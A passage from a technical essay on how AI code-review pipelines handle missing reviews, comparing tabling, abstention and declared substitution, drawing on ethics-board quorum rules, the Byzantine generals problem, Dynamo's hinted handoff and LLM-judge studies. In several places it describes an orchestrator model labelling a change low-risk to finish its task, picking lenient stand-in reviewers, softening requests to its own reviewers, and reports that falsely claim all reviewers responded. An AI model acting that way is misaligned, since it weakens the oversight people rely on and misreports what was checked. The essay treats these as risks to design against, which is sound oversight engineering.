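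A board may need particular members present as well as a majority. Under Virginia Tech's *SOP 041.1 IRB Meeting Conduct*, a board would lose its quorum if its only nonscientist left, even with more than half of its members still in the room. Under the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences' *IRB Policy 3.2 Quorum* (2025), some studies need a reviewer with experience of the type of participant involved. If no such reviewer attends, the board defers the study to a later meeting. A review pipeline can also require a particular reviewer. For a change to login code, it could always wait for the security reviewer, even if the other two reviewers agree.

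### A version that ends

To keep tabling from becoming a hang, a team has to settle four things before any reviewer fails:

1. **A limit on retries.** For example, the harness may start the same reviewer again twice, with the same model and instructions.
2. **A deadline.** If reviews usually take about 20 minutes, two hours from the first attempt leaves room for slow reviews and both retries.
3. **A named person or role.** At the deadline, the harness sends the case to the on-call engineer, for instance, along with the verdicts that arrived and the error from the reviewer that failed.
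4. **No approval by expiry.** If that person doesn't respond either, the change stays unmerged.

Existing tools for human approval work much like this. An AWS deployment pipeline stops at an approval step, which fails if nobody responds within seven days. A separate AWS automation tool waits for designated approvers for seven days by default and 30 at most. According to GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*, a job fails automatically if nobody approves it within 30 days. None of these tools treats a missing response as approval. However, the AWS deployment pipeline labels both rejections and expired requests "Failed". A review pipeline should use a separate label, such as "expired without review", so that nobody mistakes a missing review for a rejection.

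The named person should not be the author of the change. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* describes an option that stops people from approving deployments they started. When an agent wrote the change, the rule should also exclude the developer who gave it the task.

The on-call engineer's decision doesn't count as the missing review. An accurate summary would read "two of three reviewers responded, one approved and one rejected; the on-call engineer read the change and approved it". Under the ethics rules, which are stricter, a university's officials can block a study that the board has approved but cannot approve one that it hasn't. A team could adopt that restriction for its most dangerous changes. The engineer could then obtain the missing review or keep holding the change, but could not merge it without that review.

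The author may also edit a change while it waits, and the approvals already on file then apply only to the old version. GitHub does not accept checks from earlier commits for this reason, and a review pipeline should likewise rerun all its reviewers after an edit.

### What waiting costs

Tabling delays any change that is missing a review. At the 2% failure rate assumed earlier, that is about 6% of changes, but most of them shouldn't need a person. Retries can recover brief failures, and provider outages tend to be short. *Fail-Open LLM Architecture* (A3E Ecosystem) cites TU Delft research that put the median recovery time at the major AI providers between 46 and 74 minutes. Most code changes can wait that long, but a fix for a website that is down often can't, so it needs a different rule.

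A single unreliable reviewer can also stop all work. Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines, can call an outside check known as an admission webhook before it accepts a change. Cisco warns that if this check also covers Kubernetes' own components, one failed call can prevent them from starting and bring down the whole cluster, so it advises operators to exclude them. A review pipeline can get stuck the same way if the fix for a broken reviewer has to pass that reviewer. The team therefore needs to exempt such fixes from that review and have a person approve them.

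For ordinary changes, the harness can use a circuit breaker, which stops calling a service after repeated failures and tests it again later. A3E Ecosystem's example stops after five failures and tries again after 60 seconds. It lets work through unreviewed while calls are stopped, but a circuit breaker can instead hold the work and alert the person responsible for the reviewer. Developers who cannot merge will complain quickly, which gives the team a reason to repair the reviewer or openly remove it from the panel. If the pipeline lets work through without the review, the reviewer can stay broken for weeks.

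The most serious problem is that the people who decide the tabled cases get tired. Suppose a team submits 25 changes an hour and its reviewers are down for four hours, as OpenAI's service was in December 2024. An engineer who receives 100 cases at once will probably skim them. If the engineer approves every case in which the two available reviewers disagree, bad changes pass with probability 0.36 in the worked example, the same as with default approval. The record would look better, though, because each change would be listed as approved by a person.

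The remedy is to send people fewer cases. During an outage, the harness can pause the deadlines and send the engineer one alert about the outage. When the service returns, the reviewers can work through the queue, and only the changes that still lack a decisive verdict go to a person. The team can also limit how many cases each person receives in a day and occasionally include a change with a known fault. If the engineer approves it, the team knows that human review has stopped working.

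### When failing open is right

A3E Ecosystem, which builds trading and content systems, argues that a reviewer should almost never block a decision. In its design, one model produces an answer and another reviews it. If the reviewer fails, the program logs a warning and returns the answer unchanged. The company argues that if a failed review blocked the answer, the system would be only as reliable as its weakest stage, and that for most products a slightly worse answer does far less harm than no answer.

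That depends on the costs. Suppose that a share *q* of changes are bad, a working review would block a bad change with probability *c*, a bad change does harm *H*, and waiting costs *D*. Failing open causes extra harm of *qcH* per change on average, so it is cheaper than waiting when

*qcH* < *D*.

If 5% of changes are bad and the review catches 80% of the bad ones, failing open does less harm on average than waiting, as long as a bad change does less than 25 times as much harm as the delay. This comparison slightly understates the case for failing open, because a working reviewer would also block some good changes.

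By this test, failing open is right for a draft that a person will read anyway, a product recommendation, or a correction to a code comment. It can also be right for an emergency fix that is easy to undo, because delay would do so much harm. It is wrong for changes to logins, payments or stored data, where one mistake may be serious or irreversible. A3E Ecosystem makes exceptions for moving money and for regulated output such as medical advice. But it lets trading signals through without review, and these also move money if a program trades on them automatically.

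The company also points out that provider outages amount to hours per month. This weakens its argument, since a pipeline that waits would be blocked for only those hours. The company treats a reviewer failure rate above 5% as a warning sign. If a single reviewer misses 20% of bad answers, failing open 5% of the time raises the share of bad answers that get through from 20% to 24%. A warning in the log doesn't show the recipient which answers went unreviewed, so those answers should be labeled as unreviewed.

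A team can use different policies for different cases. Gilbert and Lynch describe systems in which looking up a product may return old data but a purchase has to be consistent. The ethics rules also distinguish by risk. One experienced reviewer can approve some minimal-risk research alone, but only the full board can disapprove it. In Kubernetes, administrators choose for each check whether to let requests through (fail open) or reject them (fail closed) when the check fails. VMware's Tanzu guide *Admission Control* recommends failing closed for security checks and says that failing open may be safe for less critical ones, possibly with a later check as a backup. A review pipeline could similarly merge a low-risk change at once and review it when the reviewer recovers.

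The choice has to be explicit, because a default may already be in effect. According to KEDA's *Admission Webhooks*, the validation check in version 2.13 of this Kubernetes add-on fails open unless an administrator changes the setting. The orchestrator also shouldn't make the choice after a reviewer has failed, because a model inclined to finish the task could label the change low-risk. If the harness instead applies a fixed list of files and operations before the review starts, the model can't influence the choice.

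## Abstention: deciding with the reviews that arrived

Under abstention, the pipeline records the gap and decides from the verdicts that arrived, without waiting for the missing review or replacing it. Suppose that in the login example the first reviewer approves the change, the second crashes and the third rejects it. The record shows one approval, one rejection and one gap, and the rule has to produce a decision from the two verdicts. Romitelli's repaired scoring system, which keeps a failed review in the record but out of the average, is a form of abstention.

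Here, "abstention" describes the pipeline's policy, not a voter's choice as in everyday speech. A reviewer that answers without giving a verdict "declines".

### Declined reviews and lost reviews

A reviewer may decline because a safety classifier stops it or because it concludes that it can't judge the change. A review is lost if the reviewer crashes or its connection drops. Either way, the count is one review short, but a decline can carry information about the change.

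Suppose a reviewer declines to judge 5% of good changes and 20% of bad ones, because confusing code is more often wrong. If 5% of all changes are bad, a decline raises the probability that this one is bad from 5% to about 17%. A server fault that affects good and bad changes equally leaves it at 5%. A timeout is not direct evidence about quality, but it suggests that the change is large. Declines are not always a bad sign, since a classifier that reacts to security topics may stop reviews of good and bad login changes equally often. A team can check whether its reviewers decline bad changes more often by running them on changes with known faults.

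*JudgeSense* distinguishes the two kinds of gap. Each call to a judge ends in a verdict, a refusal flagged by the provider, or malformed output, meaning a finished answer that the program cannot read. When the benchmark compares a judge's answers to two wordings of the same question, it counts malformed output as a disagreement because the model completed a response, but excludes refusals because the model never reached a judgment.

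To detect refusals, a harness has to check for each provider's label. Anthropic uses "refusal", services that follow OpenAI's format use "content_filter", and Google uses "SAFETY" or "RECITATION". A harness that checks for only one of these will record no refusals from the other providers. The Claude Sonnet judge that declined a quarter of the benchmark's relevance test returned malformed output on another 22.4% of calls. A harness that counted both as format errors would report an error rate of nearly half and hide how often the model had declined to judge passages from COVID-19 research.

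### Counting when one verdict is missing

The rule in the worked example requires two approvals out of three but doesn't cover the case where only two verdicts arrive. Each way of extending it favours either approval or rejection. In the table, as before, each reviewer independently approves 20% of bad changes and rejects 10% of good ones.

| Rule for the two remaining verdicts | Bad changes that pass | Good changes blocked | Changes left undecided |
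|---|---|---|---|
| Two approvals still needed | 0.04 | 0.19 | None |
| One approval is enough | 0.36 | 0.01 | None |
| Decide only if both agree | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.32 of bad, 0.18 of good |

If the rule still requires two approvals, a bad change passes only when both reviewers miss the fault, with probability 0.2² = 0.04. A good change needs both to approve it, so the pipeline blocks it with probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The outcome is always the same as filling the empty slot with "reject". Lowering the requirement to one approval is equivalent to filling it with "approve". The full panel passes a bad change with probability 0.104 and blocks a good one with probability 0.028, and both values lie between those for the two rules.

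When one of three reviews is missing, requiring "a majority of those who voted" also treats the absence as a rejection, because more than half of two is two. In the chemical-hazard study, where the two remaining models had to agree, a lost call likewise counted against every hazard code. This bias can disappear when an even number of verdicts is missing. If a panel of five needs three approvals and loses two reviews, a majority of the remaining three is two approvals, which is equivalent to counting one missing reviewer as an approval and the other as a rejection. The rule then favors neither approval nor rejection, although the smaller panel makes more mistakes.

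The difference between the rules is smaller if reviewers make the same mistakes. When half of their misses are shared, as in the earlier beta-factor example, 11.1% of bad changes pass if both reviewers must approve and 28.9% pass if one approval is enough.

The rules give different decisions only when the two reviewers disagree, so a team can choose between them by looking at those cases. If 50 of 1,000 changes are bad, the reviewers would disagree on about 16 bad changes and 171 good ones. Merging these changes lets the 16 bad ones through, and blocking them stops the 171 good ones. Merging therefore does less harm overall if a bad merge is less than about 11 times as harmful as wrongly blocking a good change. That may be true of a documentation page, but it is unlikely for the login code. The third rule avoids the choice by sending disagreements to another policy, such as tabling.

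Abstention also needs a minimum number of reviews. If two of three reviews are missing, nothing can pass under a rule that requires two approvals, and a single reviewer decides under a rule that requires one. If all three reviewers are down, which can happen when they share a usage limit, a rule that merges unless someone rejects would merge every change. The pipeline has to hold the change when fewer than the minimum number of reviews arrive.

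### The default order in the Byzantine generals problem

One of the best-known algorithms in distributed computing replaces missing messages with a fixed value. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, imagine generals around an enemy city who have to agree, by messenger, whether to attack or retreat. Some may be traitors, who can send false messages or none at all. The paper reduces the problem to a commander who sends an order to several lieutenants, and requires two guarantees:

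1. All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
2. If the commander is loyal, they obey the order that the commander sent.

With spoken messages, this is possible only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal, so tolerating one traitor takes at least four generals. With four, the commander sends an order to each of the three lieutenants, and a lieutenant who receives nothing uses "retreat". Each lieutenant then sends his value, whether the order he received or the default, to the other two, who again use "retreat" for anything that doesn't arrive. Each lieutenant now has three values and obeys the majority.

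Suppose the commander is a traitor who sends "attack" to the first two lieutenants and nothing to the third, who defaults to "retreat". All three lieutenants end up with two "attacks" and one "retreat", so they all attack. If only the first lieutenant receives "attack", all three have one "attack" and two "retreats", so they all retreat. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant is a silent traitor, the other two each have two copies of the real order and one default, so they obey the commander.

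When the third lieutenant passes on "retreat", the other two can't tell whether the commander ordered it or it replaced a missing order. But every general knows the rule in advance, so nobody is deceived about what "retreat" can mean. The algorithm guarantees only that the loyal lieutenants will act together and will follow a loyal commander, and both guarantees hold when a default is used. Lamport and colleagues point out that the algorithm can't make a faulty source's information meaningful.

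When a pipeline silently fills in a missing review, readers of the report don't know that "approve" might mean no review arrived, and the report is wrong that three reviewers judged the change. A team could use a default openly by writing "missing counts as a rejection" into its decision rule and recording "missing, counted as a rejection" each time a review is missing.

The proof would work equally well with "attack" as the default instead of "retreat", but the choice still affects the outcome. In the full problem, every general sends an opinion and the majority decides, so silence counts as a vote to retreat.

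The algorithm also assumes that messages from loyal generals always arrive and that the receiver can detect when one is absent. In practice, detection requires a timeout, a known maximum time for producing and delivering a message, and clocks that stay close together. Under these assumptions, the default never replaces a loyal general's message. Reviews by language models have no such maximum time, so a default may replace a verdict that a working reviewer is about to deliver. According to the paper, a broken communication line counts toward the number of failures the algorithm can tolerate, so four generals can tolerate one traitor or one broken line, but not both.

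### When missing reviews are not a random sample

Abstention also affects what a team learns about its reviewers, because the team can score only the verdicts it has. Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of faults in small changes and 50% in large ones, and a tenth of all faults are in large changes. If it answered every time, it would miss 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 50% = 14% of faults. If it runs out of time on every large change, the team can score it only on small ones, so its measured miss rate falls to 10%. But it catches nothing in the large changes, so 19% of all faults get past it.

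Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst may ignore the process that caused the gaps. The textbook chapter *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* describes three categories that come from this work. Applied to reviews, they are:

- **Missing completely at random.** Every review has the same chance of going missing, as when a network fault interrupts calls regardless of their content.
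- **Missing at random.** The chance depends only on things the team has recorded. For instance, a time limit may cut off reviews of large changes, but among changes of the same size, it cuts off approvals and rejections equally often.
- **Missing not at random.** The chance depends on the missing verdict itself, even among changes that look the same in the records. This happens if rejections reach the output limit more often than approvals.

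The term “missing at random” is confusing because the missing reviews it describes can be concentrated in one kind of change. Seaman, Galati and colleagues report in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* (2013) that even statisticians have used the term inconsistently.

A team can calculate an overall miss rate directly from the available reviews only under the first condition. Under the second, it has to calculate the rate for each size of change separately and then combine them. If the reviewer in the example answered on a random half of the large changes, its raw miss rate would be 12.1%. Weighting the rates for the two sizes by their true shares of all changes would give the correct 14%. But if the reviewer never answers on large changes, weighting can't correct the result, because the team has no miss rate for that size.

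The team can still calculate limits on the overall miss rate. A tenth of the faults are in unreviewed changes, so the rate is 9% if the reviewer would have caught all of those faults and 19% if it would have caught none. The difference between the limits always equals the share of faults in unreviewed changes, so that share is worth reporting. *JudgeSense* publishes worst-case limits of this kind next to its main estimates.

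Evidence is mixed on whether model judges fail more often on difficult cases. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* found a clear pattern in the missing scores of one judge, Gemma 4 31B. The judge failed to give only 137 of its 8,400 scores (1.6%), but this affected 10.4% of the answers it scored. Of the missing scores, 107 were for correctness and completeness, the two criteria whose prompts also contain a reference answer.

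The same judge failed to score answers more often when they had reached their length limit. There were 35 such answers, and nearly all ended in repeated, unrelated or invented text. The judge omitted 8 of their 70 correctness and completeness scores (11%), compared with 4% for all other answers. Eight missing scores are too few to give a reliable rate, but they were for the answers where a score would have been most useful.

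Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, found no such pattern. The study lost 15 of 500 prompts to unreadable verdicts from a Gemini judge, and these prompts resembled the rest in the relative length and formatting of the answers being compared. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that about 24% of one judge's verdicts were unreadable, with no identifiable type of prompt causing them. However, most prompts still had at least nine readable verdicts out of ten. If the failures had been independent, only about 27% of prompts would have had that many, so some prompts must have caused far more failures than others.

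Comparisons like these can reveal a link to length or topic, but not what the missing verdicts would have been. To find that out, a team has to obtain some of them. It could have a person judge a random sample of the changes with a missing review, or rerun the same reviewer on them with a much longer time limit.

### Why a guessed verdict is not an observation

In statistics, imputation means filling a gap in the data with an estimated value. It is a respectable method, but treating a single estimate as real data makes the result look more certain than it is.

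Suppose a team commissions 100 independent scores for a reviewer's work and 60 arrive, with a standard deviation of 10. The standard error of the average, which measures how far it is likely to be from the true value, is 10/√60 = 1.29. If a program fills the 40 gaps with the average of the other scores, the average stays the same, but the standard deviation falls to 7.7 because 40 of the values equal the average. The program also counts all 100 values as scores, so it reports a standard error of 7.7/√100 = 0.77, which is 40% lower even though no more reviews arrived.

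The usual remedy is multiple imputation. The analyst fills the gaps several times, each time drawing different plausible values, and analyses each completed set. With *k* sets, the variance of the final estimate is

*W* + (1 + 1/*k*)*B*,

where *W* is the average of the squared standard errors and *B* is the variance between the *k* results. The more the guesses change the result, the larger *B* becomes, so the uncertainty about the missing data remains visible. The method still depends on a good model of why the data are missing.

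Multiple imputation can help estimate a reviewer's miss rate, but it can't supply a verdict on a particular change. A program might predict from two approvals that the third reviewer would also approve, and it would usually be right, but the prediction would add no information to those two verdicts.

Counting a guessed approval as a third verdict still changes what a reader would reasonably conclude. In the worked example, any one reviewer is 4.5 times as likely to approve a good change as a bad one. If 5% of changes are bad, about 1 in 390 changes with two independent approvals is bad, compared with about 1 in 1,700 with three. A reader who sees "three of three approved" when one approval was a guess will underestimate the risk by a factor of about 4.5.

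The guess is also likely to be least reliable when it can affect the decision. In the worked example, a filler changes the decision only if the two real reviewers disagree, and many of those cases are probably close calls. Yorke had GPT-4.1 compare the same pairs of answers several times with identical settings, and the result changed on 21.2% of prompts. It changed on 43.4% of prompts when a separate run had rated the two answers as equal, and on about 5% at the two largest differences in rating. Another program has little chance of predicting a judge's verdict on a close case if the judge cannot reliably reproduce it.

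### What model-judged evaluations do with absent verdicts

Researchers who use language models as judges face the same question when they calculate results, and they answer it differently. This table shows the shares of verdicts they report as missing, refused or unreadable.

| Evaluation | Share without a usable verdict | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference* | 0 of 72,620 | Would count as a safety failure |
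| Yorke, GPT-4.1 runs | 4 of 17,000 | Prompt left out of the comparison |
| *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* | 0 to 1.6%, depending on the judge | Only answers that all five judges scored are compared |
| *Inside the Unfair Judge* | Under 3% for every judge | Left out |
| *Pinned and Still Unstable*, first stage | About 24% for one judge, about 0% for the other | Left out |

The rule for handling missing verdicts matters little when almost none are missing. A judge that is right on 80% of its readable verdicts has an accuracy of 80% if researchers leave out the missing ones. If they count them as errors, its accuracy is 77.6% when 3% are missing and 61% when 24% are missing. Giving half credit, as *LaoBench* does when it records an invalid comparison as a tie, would produce 73% in the latter case. A reader can't interpret any of these numbers without knowing the rule and the share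 of verdicts that was missing.

Leaving out incomplete cases can also discard good data. In Yorke's study, each prompt needed 34 readable verdicts to enter the comparison across all runs, so 4 unreadable verdicts removed 4 of the 500 prompts, along with every other verdict on them. A review pipeline would lose data in the same way if it measured its reviewers only on changes with no missing reviews. *Inside the Unfair Judge* gives a better reason for leaving cases out than a low failure rate. The mix of failure types differed by no more than one percentage point between the original and the altered inputs, so dropping the failures should not have favoured either group.

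The strictest rules discard unclear verdicts. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judge models, treats missing, ambiguous and conflicting decisions as invalid and never infers a verdict from the judge's explanation. It also rejects answers that leave the template "A/B/Tie" unfilled. It reports the share of expected verdicts that were valid, so readers can see when a judge's score leaves out questions it skipped. *SLMJury* searches much harder for a verdict, but if it finds none, it doesn't count the judge's answer as correct.

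*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) comes closest to a policy for a working pipeline. In its cascade, a first judge decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a second. The system retries after a failed connection or a rate limit, up to three attempts in total, and records each one. It never repairs an answer that breaks the format or reruns the judge to get a better one. An invalid answer from the first judge always sends the case to the second, and an invalid answer from the second counts as an error.

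High failure rates are often avoidable. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* reports that one judge, gpt-oss-20b, returned unreadable output on more than 20% of prompts, although most models rarely did. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, the 24% came from a fault in the researchers' text generation setup, not from the judge's ability. After they required a fixed output structure, at least 99.8% of verdicts were valid for every judge and benchmark. A team whose reviewers often return unreadable verdicts should fix the output format before choosing a counting rule. But a fixed structure can't prevent crashes or timeouts, and a model that has to fill in a decision field may write "accept" when it would otherwise have declined to judge. The format therefore needs a third option, such as "unable to judge".

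## Declared substitution, and the three policies compared

The remaining policy is declared substitution. If the second reviewer in the login example crashes, the harness starts a named stand-in, and the decision rule again applies to three verdicts. Whether the substitute verdict is as good as the missing one depends on who gave it and how.

### When a stand-in counts as a reviewer

The team commissioned the second review to get a judgment of this change from a reviewer who might notice what the other two missed. A stand-in can do that job if it meets six conditions:

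1. A rule that the team fixed before the failure selects it.
2. It is neither the author of the change nor the orchestrator.
3. It gives its verdict without seeing the others.
4. It receives the same material and instructions as the reviewer it replaces.
5. It is unlikely to make the same mistakes as the remaining reviewers.
6. The record names both the stand-in and the reviewer it replaces.

Without a fixed rule, the orchestrator can ask several stand-ins and keep the first approval. In the worked example, both real reviewers approve 4% of bad changes and split on another 32%, where the stand-in decides. If the orchestrator tries up to three stand-ins that each miss 20% of bad changes, at least one approves a bad change 48.8% of the time. The panel then passes 0.04 + 0.32 × 0.488 = 19.6% of bad changes, about as many as a single reviewer. The orchestrator could also pick a lenient model.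 One that misses 77% of bad changes, like the least lenient of the seven lenient models in the BOBA test, raises the figure to 28.6%. The rule therefore has to specify the stand-in in advance and allow substitution only when a review is missing, not when it is unfavorable. A provider's automatic fallback doesn't meet the first requirement if the team doesn't know in advance which model it will get.

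If the author supplies the missing review and repeats its own mistake 90% of the time, about 33% of bad changes pass. An orchestrator that didn't write the change is still a poor substitute reviewer, because it has read the other verdicts and has a task to finish.

A stand-in can see the other reviewers' verdicts by accident. The harness usually starts it after the other reviews are in the orchestrator's context, and if the orchestrator writes the request, it may include them. If the stand-in copies the first reviewer's verdict half the time and judges independently otherwise, the panel passes 15.2% of bad changes and blocks 6.4% of good ones, compared with 10.4% and 2.8% if the stand-in always judges independently.

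A stand-in also needs everything the original reviewer had. Suppose only the second reviewer could open the code for password resets. A stand-in that receives just the diff can't discover that old sessions survive a reset, and its approval hides that nobody read that code. The harness should resend the original reviewer's stored request, because a new one from the orchestrator may be milder, as Greenblatt noticed when agents instructed their own reviewers.

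The stand-in should usually run on a different model from the other reviewers, so that it doesn't repeat their mistakes, but not on a much weaker one. If the stand-in is a second run of the first reviewer's model, the panel passes about 14% of bad changes, as in the earlier fallback example. With a fully independent stand-in, the panel passes more than that if the stand-in misses more than about 31% of bad changes.

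Naming the stand-in lets others check the remaining conditions, though it doesn't change the panel's error rates. It also lets the team keep the stand-in's results out of the second reviewer's statistics. If an unnamed stand-in that misses 40% of bad changes covers a tenth of the second reviewer's work, the second reviewer appears to miss 22% when the true figure is 20%. And if an unnamed stand-in later proves faulty, the team can't find the changes it reviewed.

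### Sloppy quorums and hinted handoff

Some databases use labelled stand-ins too. *Amazon's Dynamo* (All Things Distributed, 2007) reproduces a paper by Amazon engineers on Dynamo, the storage system behind the company's shopping carts. Dynamo had to accept new data while some of its servers were down so that customers could still add items to their carts.

Dynamo keeps each item on *N* servers, typically three. A write succeeds once *W* servers have stored it, and a read returns once *R* servers have answered. If *N* is 3 and both *W* and *R* are 2, the servers that answer a read always include one that stored the latest write, just as any two majorities overlap in Raft. In general, this overlap is guaranteed if *R* + *W* is greater than *N*, but only if reads and writes use the same *N* servers.

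Dynamo gives up that restriction. It uses the first *N* healthy servers on a list, which the paper calls a sloppy quorum. If an item belongs on servers A, B and C, and A is down during a write, the following happens:

1. The server coordinating the write skips A and sends A's copy to D, the next healthy server on the list.
2. The copy carries a hint, which names A as the intended server.
3. D stores the copy in a separate database, and its reply counts toward *W*.
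4. D scans that database periodically. When it detects that A has recovered, it sends A the copy.
5. Once the transfer has succeeded, D may delete its own copy.

This procedure is called hinted handoff. Every substitution is labelled, but a read may no longer return the latest successful write. Suppose A and B are unreachable, and a write succeeds on C and D. A and B come back, and a customer opens the cart before the handoff. If A and B answer first, Dynamo has the two answers it needs and returns the old cart. The hint records where D's copy belongs, but it doesn't ensure that the servers answering the read include one that took the write. Dynamo waits briefly for late answers and uses C's newer version to update A and B, but the customer has already seen the old cart.

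The stand-in can also fail before it hands over its copy, so Dynamo's servers compare their contents in the background and repair any differences. Amazon could accept these risks because the shop's software can easily merge conflicting versions of a shopping cart.

Cassandra, another database with hinted handoff, doesn't count the stand-in. According to Apache Cassandra's *Hints*, the coordinating server saves a hint when it can't reach one of an item's three servers, by default for up to three hours of downtime. But a write that requires a quorum succeeds only when two of those three confirm it. DataStax's *About hinted handoff writes*, which documents an older version, states that a hinted write doesn't count toward the required number. If too few of the intended servers are running, the program gets an error. A review pipeline can treat a doubtful stand-in the same way, by showing its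 comments to the author but leaving its verdict out of the count.

The comparison with databases fails at the handoff. D holds exactly the data that A should have stored, so sending it to A completes the original write, but a stand-in's verdict is a separate judgment that the missing reviewer can't take over. The harness can instead save the review request under the missing reviewer's name and run it when that reviewer recovers. If the late review finds a fault, the team can undo the merge. If it finds none, the team still learns how the two reviewers compare on the same change.

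### Alternates on ethics boards

Research ethics boards also need a way to replace absent members. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance, *Institutional Review Boards Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), a member who can't attend may not send a colleague to vote. If the board's procedures allow it, the colleague may attend as a consultant to gather information for the absent member, but may not join the deliberation or count toward the quorum.

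An alternate may vote if the board has formally appointed them. The roster should list which members each alternate can replace. The alternate should have qualifications comparable to the absent member's and review the same material that member would have received. Members with a conflict of interest can take part in a review only to provide information. That would also be a reasonable role for the author of a code change.

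Some institutions specify what "comparable" means. Queen's University's *SOP 201 Composition of the REB* doesn't allow a non-scientist to replace a scientist. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Organization Policy on Alternate IRB Members* (2025) lets members of one internal board stand in on another only within the same area of expertise. The Government of Canada's *TCPS 2 (2022)*, the national policy on research ethics, says that substitutes should not alter the board's required composition, which includes a member knowledgeable in ethics and one from outside the institution. Likewise, a stand-in for the security reviewer in a review pipeline has to be good at finding security faults, even if another model is better overall.

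Under joint 2017 guidance from HHS and the FDA, the minutes must name any alternate who replaces a member. If the member stepped aside because of a conflict of interest, the minutes should also name that member and give the reason. The minutes must show how many members voted for, voted against and abstained, so the guidance lists describing votes only as "passed unanimously" as an example of noncompliance. University of Nevada, Reno's *IRB Committee Membership* requires the minutes to identify both the alternate and the member replaced. An alternate who attends without replacing anyone can't take part in final approval decisions, so a board can't gain extra votes by inviting its alternates.

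A review pipeline could keep a similar record: "Reviewer 2 timed out after two retries. Under the standing rule, reviewer S replaced it, received the same request and rejected the change." The record should also name the model behind each reviewer.

The one difference between the boards' rules and the six conditions is that an alternate hears the other members' arguments before voting. The board is supposed to deliberate, while the decision rule in the worked example counts separate judgments. The FDA also says that if one board disapproves a study and the investigator submits it to another, the second board should receive the first board's written reasons, which makes it harder to shop around for a lenient board. A pipeline can guard against the same abuse without showing the stand-in earlier verdicts, because the harness can log every attempt for the report's readers.

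These documents set out what boards should do. They don't measure whether alternates judge studies as well as the members they replace.

### One reviewer called twice

Sometimes the only reviewer available is one that has already reviewed the work. *MeshHeal* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of agents that pass tasks to each other and review each other's work without an orchestrator. The system is designed to cope with agents that still respond but have become worse at their tasks.

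A neighboring agent with the relevant ability first scores each piece of work from 0 to 1 in three separate calls, and the system takes the median. The system brings in a committee of two reviewers if the score is low, if the three scores differ widely, or if there is already doubt about the agent that did the work. The two reviewers score separately, read each other's scores and explanations, and then score the work again. If the average of their final scores is 0.40 or less, the reviewers help write a replacement.

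If only one eligible reviewer is available for the committee, the system calls it twice, in separate contexts labelled Reviewer A and Reviewer B. Neither call sees the other's answer in the first round, so the second isn't drawn into agreeing with the first. Two calls also reduce the effect of random errors, but they can't supply knowledge the model lacks. And if the reviewer has degraded undetected, both reviews come from a degraded agent, whereas a second agent might still be sound.

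The worked example puts a number on this. Suppose the first reviewer runs again to fill the second reviewer's slot, and the errors of its two runs have correlation *r*. A bad change then passes with probability

0.104 + 0.096*r*,

and the panel blocks a good change with probability 0.028 + 0.072*r*. If *r* is 0, the second run is as good as an independent reviewer. If *r* is 1, it is no better than a copy of the first verdict. Separate contexts help only to the extent that they lower *r*.

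Chen and colleagues don't report separate results for the reused reviewer. In their nearest comparison, they removed the committee and had one reviewer make the final judgment and write any correction. On a set of reasoning tasks with two of the six agents degraded, accuracy was 86.5% with one reviewer and 90.0% with the committee. When all the agents were healthy, the single reviewer scored slightly higher, 90.9% to 89.9%. The committee adds another reviewer, discussion and a second proposed correction, so the gain with degraded agents can't be credited to the extra reviewer alone.

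The experiments were also a poor test of whether using a different reviewer matters, because all healthy agents reviewed with the same model, gpt-oss-120b, so a committee of two healthy agents was already two runs of one model. The reviewers' task was fairly easy too, since the degraded agents used a model with only about a billion parameters and their work received an average initial score of 0.08, compared with 0.89 for healthy agents. In larger networks with few connections, where the system sometimes has to reuse a reviewer, accuracy stayed within one percentage point of that in fully connected networks. This suggests that reuse did little harm there, but it doesn't show what would happen on a panel of different models.

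MeshHeal sets its rule in advance, which is better than improvising after a failure. However, a report that listed Reviewer A and Reviewer B as two reviewers would mislead its readers. It should list them as "one reviewer, run twice". In a review pipeline, the two runs should count as one vote. If they disagree, the pipeline should look for another reviewer.

### The policies side by side

The table applies each policy to the worked example, in which the second of three reviews is missing. Silent substitution is included for comparison.

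| Policy | Bad changes passed | Good changes blocked | Delay | What the reader learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent substitution, copied verdict | 0.200 | 0.100 | None | "Three of three responded", which is false |
| Silent substitution, default approval | 0.360 | 0.010 | None | "Three of three responded", which is false |
| Tabling, and the review arrives | 0.104 | 0.028 | Up to two hours | The review is late, then all three verdicts |
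| Tabling, and an engineer approves every split | 0.360 | 0.010 | Over two hours | Two verdicts and the engineer's decision |
| Abstention, two approvals needed | 0.040 | 0.190 | None | Two of three responded |
| Abstention, one approval needed | 0.360 | 0.010 | None | Two of three responded |
| Declared substitution, independent stand-in | 0.104 | 0.028 | About 20 minutes | Two verdicts, plus one from a named stand-in |
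| Declared substitution, same model as another reviewer | 0.140 | 0.055 | About 20 minutes | Two verdicts, plus one from a named stand-in |

*Error rates are probabilities for a change with one missing review. Delays assume a two-hour deadline for tabling and 20 minutes for a new review. The last row uses an error correlation of 0.375.*

Two of the openly reported policies pass as many bad changes as a silent default approval, so honest reporting alone doesn't make a check strong. With open reporting, though, the reader knows a review is missing and can look more closely.

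If an independent stand-in is as accurate as the reviewer it replaces, using it gives the same error rates as waiting for that reviewer, usually with less delay.

Abstention with two approvals, which requires both remaining reviewers to approve, is the strictest policy in the table. If 50 of 1,000 changes with a missing review are bad, this policy stops about 3 more bad changes than using an independent stand-in, but it also blocks about 154 more good ones. It does less harm overall only if a bad merge is at least 48 times as harmful as wrongly blocking a good change.

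A team can also combine the policies. If the two available reviewers agree, the pipeline decides at once and reports that two of three responded. If they disagree, it calls the stand-in, and if the stand-in fails too, it tables the change. With an independent stand-in, the error rates match the full panel's. If 5% of changes are bad, about 19% of the changes with a missing review need the stand-in. The request to the stand-in should not mention the disagreement.

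### Edits, deployments and safety evaluations

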